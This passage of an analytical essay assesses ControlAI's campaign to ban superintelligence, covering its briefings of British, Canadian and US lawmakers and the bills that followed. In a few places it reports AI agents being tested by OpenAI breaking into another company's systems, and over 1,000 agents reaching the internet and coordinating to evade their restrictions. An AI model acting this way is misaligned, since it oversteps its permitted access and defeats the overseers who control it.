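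Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan challenge the substance of the case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society and take seriously the idea that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they think how fast people and organisations change will matter more than what the models can do. They would reform institutions and make society more resilient. Miotti's case for a ban depends on an assumption they do not make, that AI that improves AI will lead to a system no one can control.

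### Does it distract people from present harms?

Critics often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called such talk "fearmongering", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 response to them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

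In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first study rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter, and those in the third rated all three.

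The existential headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they were also a distraction, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
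| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing 69 hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance. Only the first result in the table is clearly distinguishable from chance, and it is evidence against distraction. The one worrying result, the fall in perceived impact in the second study, did not recur in the larger third study.

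*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The participants read a few headlines and answered a survey, whereas critics worry about years of news coverage, research money and parliamentary time. Surveys of the public also do not measure what lawmakers do, and a minister can care about both bias and extinction but have room for only one AI bill.

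The results also give coalition-builders some support. Even people who had just read about existential threats considered immediate harms more likely. This is consistent with *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*, in which existential risk performed poorly.

### Warnings that sped up the race

Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who warned about superintelligence helped create the companies now racing to build it. If this is right, ControlAI could do more damage by succeeding than by failing. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded much of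 the work on AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, citing concerns about safety.

In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement whether raising awareness might speed up the research they feared. Both thought it entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake with governments, because officials who come to believe that AI is the key to the future will fund it for military use, as the United States has done with other powerful technologies.

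The history is strong evidence that warnings about AI can attract people to build it. It is weaker evidence that the warnings caused the race, because Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and commercial interest would probably have brought others to it. Alfour draws the opposite lesson from the same years, and thinks the movement gave the companies a head start by warning the public and political leaders, who could have stopped them, ten years too late.

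Landau-Taylor also doubts that delay would help, arguing that American institutions are getting worse and might handle superintelligence less competently in 2035 than in 2025. This argument leaves out the research that could be done in the meantime. ControlAI wants two decades partly to develop a science of intelligence, and scientific knowledge can accumulate even under a badly run government.

The prediction about the military is harder to dismiss. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but only after developing them for a quarter of a century. To give officials a reason to ban superintelligence, ControlAI has to convince them both that it would be immensely powerful and that nobody could control it. An official who accepts only the first claim has a reason to build it before China does, and from ControlAI's point of view it would have been better not to brief that official.

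## What the campaigns have achieved with lawmakers

By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers, most of them in Britain and Canada, according to Miotti (2026). Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the British parliament, gives the fullest account of their reactions in two reports on her meetings.

### Briefing British lawmakers

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) described meetings held between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, roughly a third with MPs, a third with members of the House of Lords and a third with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so she emailed lawmakers who did not know her and kept writing until they replied. More than four in five of the lawmakers knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots. One staffer told her that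 ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian who had just heard about the dangers assumed that a company's board would step in, since "that is what boards are for". She recommends answering this objection by asking whether boards always prevent harm. Because the briefings answer objections as well as fill gaps in knowledge, they involve some persuasion, the step that Alfour says ControlAI skips.

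She opens with the CAIS statement rather than asserting herself that AI could cause extinction, because a lawmaker would reply "How so?" and she thinks an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to take on that burden of proof. She hands over the statement with its list of signatories and explains who Hinton, Bengio and the company heads are. Lawmakers read the names, and some remark on seeing Bill Gates there. She then asks what could worry such people, which leads into how developers train AI. If a lawmaker suspects the company heads of hyping their products, she points to the scientists, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak.

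This method is honest, but gentler than the one Leahy and Alfour demanded in 2023, when they told experts to state their own beliefs. The lawmakers hear that eminent people fear extinction, and some who sign may simply be deferring to those people.

Before the campaign began, several MPs and staffers who looked at its text told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits she sometimes believed them. By May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed, more than enough to disprove the warning.

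García Martínez's second report, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 first briefings up to February 2026, all but 14 of them with lawmakers in person. MPs made up 42% of the sample. By May 2026 the conversion rate, meaning the share of briefed lawmakers who were not yet supporters and then signed, had reached 48.5%, according to a comparison of British campaigns by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum.

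The 48.5% conversion rate is a better measure of the briefings' success than Alfour's figures, which suggest that three in four succeed, because some supporters signed by email without a meeting or before their meeting had started. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026, which at that rate would have produced about 78 signatures. The campaign had 125 supporters, so around 47 of them probably signed without being briefed first.

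The later briefings also seem to have gone better than the early ones. If the first 70 produced about 23 signatures, the next 90 produced about 55, or roughly six for every ten briefings. Part of the difference may come from lawmakers who were briefed early but signed months later.

García Martínez thinks support began to spread by itself. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, because each signatory was taking a risk alone. The number then grew as ControlAI held more briefings. When it reached 40 to 50, supporters started introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. She wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The totals fit her account of 2025 but don't show growth speeding up after that. ControlAI gained about 11 supporters a month between mid-May and December 2025, when it passed 100, and only about five a month from then until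 May 2026. It also held few new briefings in the spring, so growth may have slowed because staff had moved on to other work rather than because they had run out of willing lawmakers.

These figures can't show that extinction is a better message than a milder one, because ControlAI reports no comparable group of lawmakers who heard the milder one. It could easily create one by alternating between versions of its text with and without the sentence about extinction. With about 90 lawmakers in each group, it would have a four in five chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points in the signing rate. The lawmakers also selected themselves. García Martínez had met fewer than one in ten of Britain's national and devolved lawmakers, and those who agree to spend 45 minutes discussing the dangers of AI with a stranger are probably more receptive than those who ignore the invitation.

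### What the supporters signed

The campaign statement has three short paragraphs. The first attributes the CAIS warning to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads. The second credits specialised AI with helping growth and public services, then warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". The third asks the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

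The text only reports what others have said about extinction, so the strongest claim that signatories make in their own name is the one about security. Its request is milder still, for regulation that Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto. A Labour backbencher could therefore sign without leaving party policy, and a Conservative could sign to remind the government of a promise it had not kept. The signatures are good evidence that lawmakers will sign a text containing the word "extinction", but much weaker evidence that they want a ban.

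García Martínez writes that ControlAI turned to prohibition later, once lawmakers understood the issue better. This is ordinary salesmanship, and ControlAI had already made its aim public in *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. But the people Leahy and Alfour accused of cowardice were using the same approach when they asked for something moderate first.

In its newer texts, ControlAI calls for the ban directly. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. It lists one supporter, the Bundestag member Matthias David Mieves. The text appears to be adapted from the Canadian one, because its last sentence assigns Canada to negotiate the regime. For Canada, ControlAI reports briefings and committee appearances but no number of signatures. ControlAI has had only one staff member in each country and started there later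 than in Britain, so the difference between 125 supporters in Britain and one in Germany is weak evidence of how unpopular a ban is. It does mean that nobody can assume a conversion rate of one in two for a text that calls for a ban.

### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months was impressive. They concluded that ControlAI's campaign, with about three staff working on Parliament, was among the fastest and most economical they had found, and that giving it more money would be an excellent investment. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied some of the figures and commented on a draft. The writers disclose all this and invite criticism.

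Their headline total mixes three kinds of lawmaker. Of the 125 supporters, 32 sit in devolved legislatures, and the other 93 divide almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. MPs matter most for passing a law, and ControlAI had about 46 of them, or 7% of the House. Counting only MPs changes the comparison:

| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
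| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 66 | 2.9 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the EU) | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 3 to 5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10 to 20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at the same pace as Zero Hour, which had fewer parliamentary staff but also had more than 75,000 registered supporters putting pressure on their own MPs. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast. If peers and members of devolved legislatures are included, ControlAI gained almost eight lawmakers a month and Zero Hour about four. Peers don't stand for election, so signing is probably less risky for them.

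The writers rate both ControlAI's and Zero Hour's requests as highly demanding. That rating is generous to ControlAI, because Zero Hour asks MPs to back a particular bill, while ControlAI asked them to remind the government of a promise. The Big Ask also committed MPs to little, since they signed a parliamentary motion with no legal force, but that campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

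ControlAI began with a much stranger subject than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. According to lgonza, the American congressman Ted Lieu was then the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net zero target. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI kept pace with Zero Hour without such help, which is a real achievement, but its progress was not as unusually fast as claimed.

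ControlAI's British subscribers had sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails. By the comparison's estimate, these produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings work far better, at least for collecting signatures, and this matters for ControlAI's plans for mass publicity.

### From signatures to a bill

After signing, supporters soon began to make the case in print and in Parliament. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, which one supporter wrote for LabourList in December 2025, cited the coalition of more than 100 parliamentarians and argued for an AI bill, with the AI Security Institute as a possible regulator. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a Lords debate by urging ministers to protect humanity from superintelligence and the risk of extinction. He feared there might be only five years left to do it (Parallel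 Parliament, 2026). García Martínez counts two Lords debates that month in which superintelligence came up, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. In February Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. The government's spokesman, Lord Leong, made no commitments in his reply, but said that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030 and that the AI Security Institute was helping to assess the risks (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

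In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties tabled NC12, an amendment that Sobel had drafted with ControlAI's help. It would change a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened large-scale harm to human life. It would also require a government report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence, but would not ban anyone from developing it. The amendment's definition of superintelligence covers AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says this definition could be the first in any law. The Commons had not yet considered NC12 by early May.

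Sobel's next proposal was the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drew up and he introduced on 8 September 2026. It would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, restrict the abilities that lead up to it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Backbenchers' bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November. The government had already refused to support the bill, although Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was looking at narrower measures on national security.

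The best evidence that British lawmakers want a ban is the letter that more than 70 MPs and peers sent to Burnham on 11 September, asking him to support Sobel's bill. Stan reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Unlike the campaign statement, the letter asks for a ban. If all the signatories had signed the statement first, about three-quarters of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster would have gone on to ask for one. The true share is probably lower, because some may not have signed the statement. Even so, the letter supports Alfour's claim that signing a vague statement can lead to signing a bolder one.

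By then, though, events outside Parliament were also alarming people. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems. Sobel called for talks on superintelligence that month in an article for PoliticsHome, describing the break-in as "an early warning shot". A politician interviewed by Fortune (2026) cited the same attack as a reason to act urgently. García Martínez herself credits sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development with some of the earlier interest. A lawmaker who signed the letter in September might have been responding to a briefing, the news or both.

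The bill and the amendment also focus less on extinction than ControlAI's strategy would suggest. The word "extinction" may help to start conversations with lawmakers, but ControlAI and its closest ally wrote both texts in the language of national security. The bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to British security if it disabled or evaded the authorities. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to "take back control", a slogan from the Brexit campaign.

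Ministers have been much harder to persuade than backbenchers. In their comparison, lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Even the campaign statement's modest request had not succeeded by July 2026. When peers asked about AI legislation that month, a minister pointed to a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

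On 30 November Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks. The September letter had asked him to use the presidency to pursue an agreement, so it may have had some influence. But in July Fortune had already described AI as one of the new prime minister's priorities, and García Martínez had briefed the Prime Minister's office months before Burnham took office. Nobody in government has publicly credited the campaign, and Burnham did not propose the ban it wanted.

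### Canada and the United States

Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher on ControlAI's staff, has led its work in Canada. In a little over nine months, ControlAI briefed more than 120 MPs and senators there, and Buteau met 34 of them in February 2026. Miotti says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti, Buteau, Leahy and people from other organisations, such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. ControlAI has testified before two Senate committees and two House committees. The hearings put the case for a ban on the official record, but no Canadian bill to enact one has followed.

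In the United States, ControlAI asks for a global ban from the start. It refuses to support moratoriums on data centres because it thinks they would do nothing about extinction. It has helped constituents send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. By spring 2026, after about nine months with little more than one full-time employee, it had met 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices. At that rate, the 18 people in its $50 million plan would need about a year and a half to meet all 535 members. ControlAI predicts three to six months, and expects meetings to become easier to get as support grows.

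Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it later that month. The bill resembles ControlAI's proposals. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is close to the threshold in *A Narrow Path*. Like Sobel's bill, it also covers the abilities that might lead to superintelligence. ControlAI has said that it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, so it may have contributed to this one.

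*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, never mentions ControlAI. The reasons it gives for the legislation are the companies' own admissions and the recent break-ins, including an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet by themselves and coordinated to get around their restrictions. For a private briefing of lawmakers, Sanders chose Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the July attack. The similarities between the bills could easily come from ideas that many people in AI safety share.

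LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays the clearest account of what moved Congress that month. Semafor reported that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a warning of human extinction. This account does not attribute the talks to ControlAI's briefings, but it fits Leahy and Alfour's older argument that experts inside the field should say plainly what they fear. In September, Representative Ro Khanna also spoke of a "civilizational extinction risk" when he proposed forbidding self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Nothing public connects that bill to ControlAI either.

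The Sanders bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use, because it forbids any system able to automate AI research and its sponsors say today's models can. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. His proposal is close to the second prohibition in *A Narrow Path*. Casar had called for such a ban in a social media post a day after METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.
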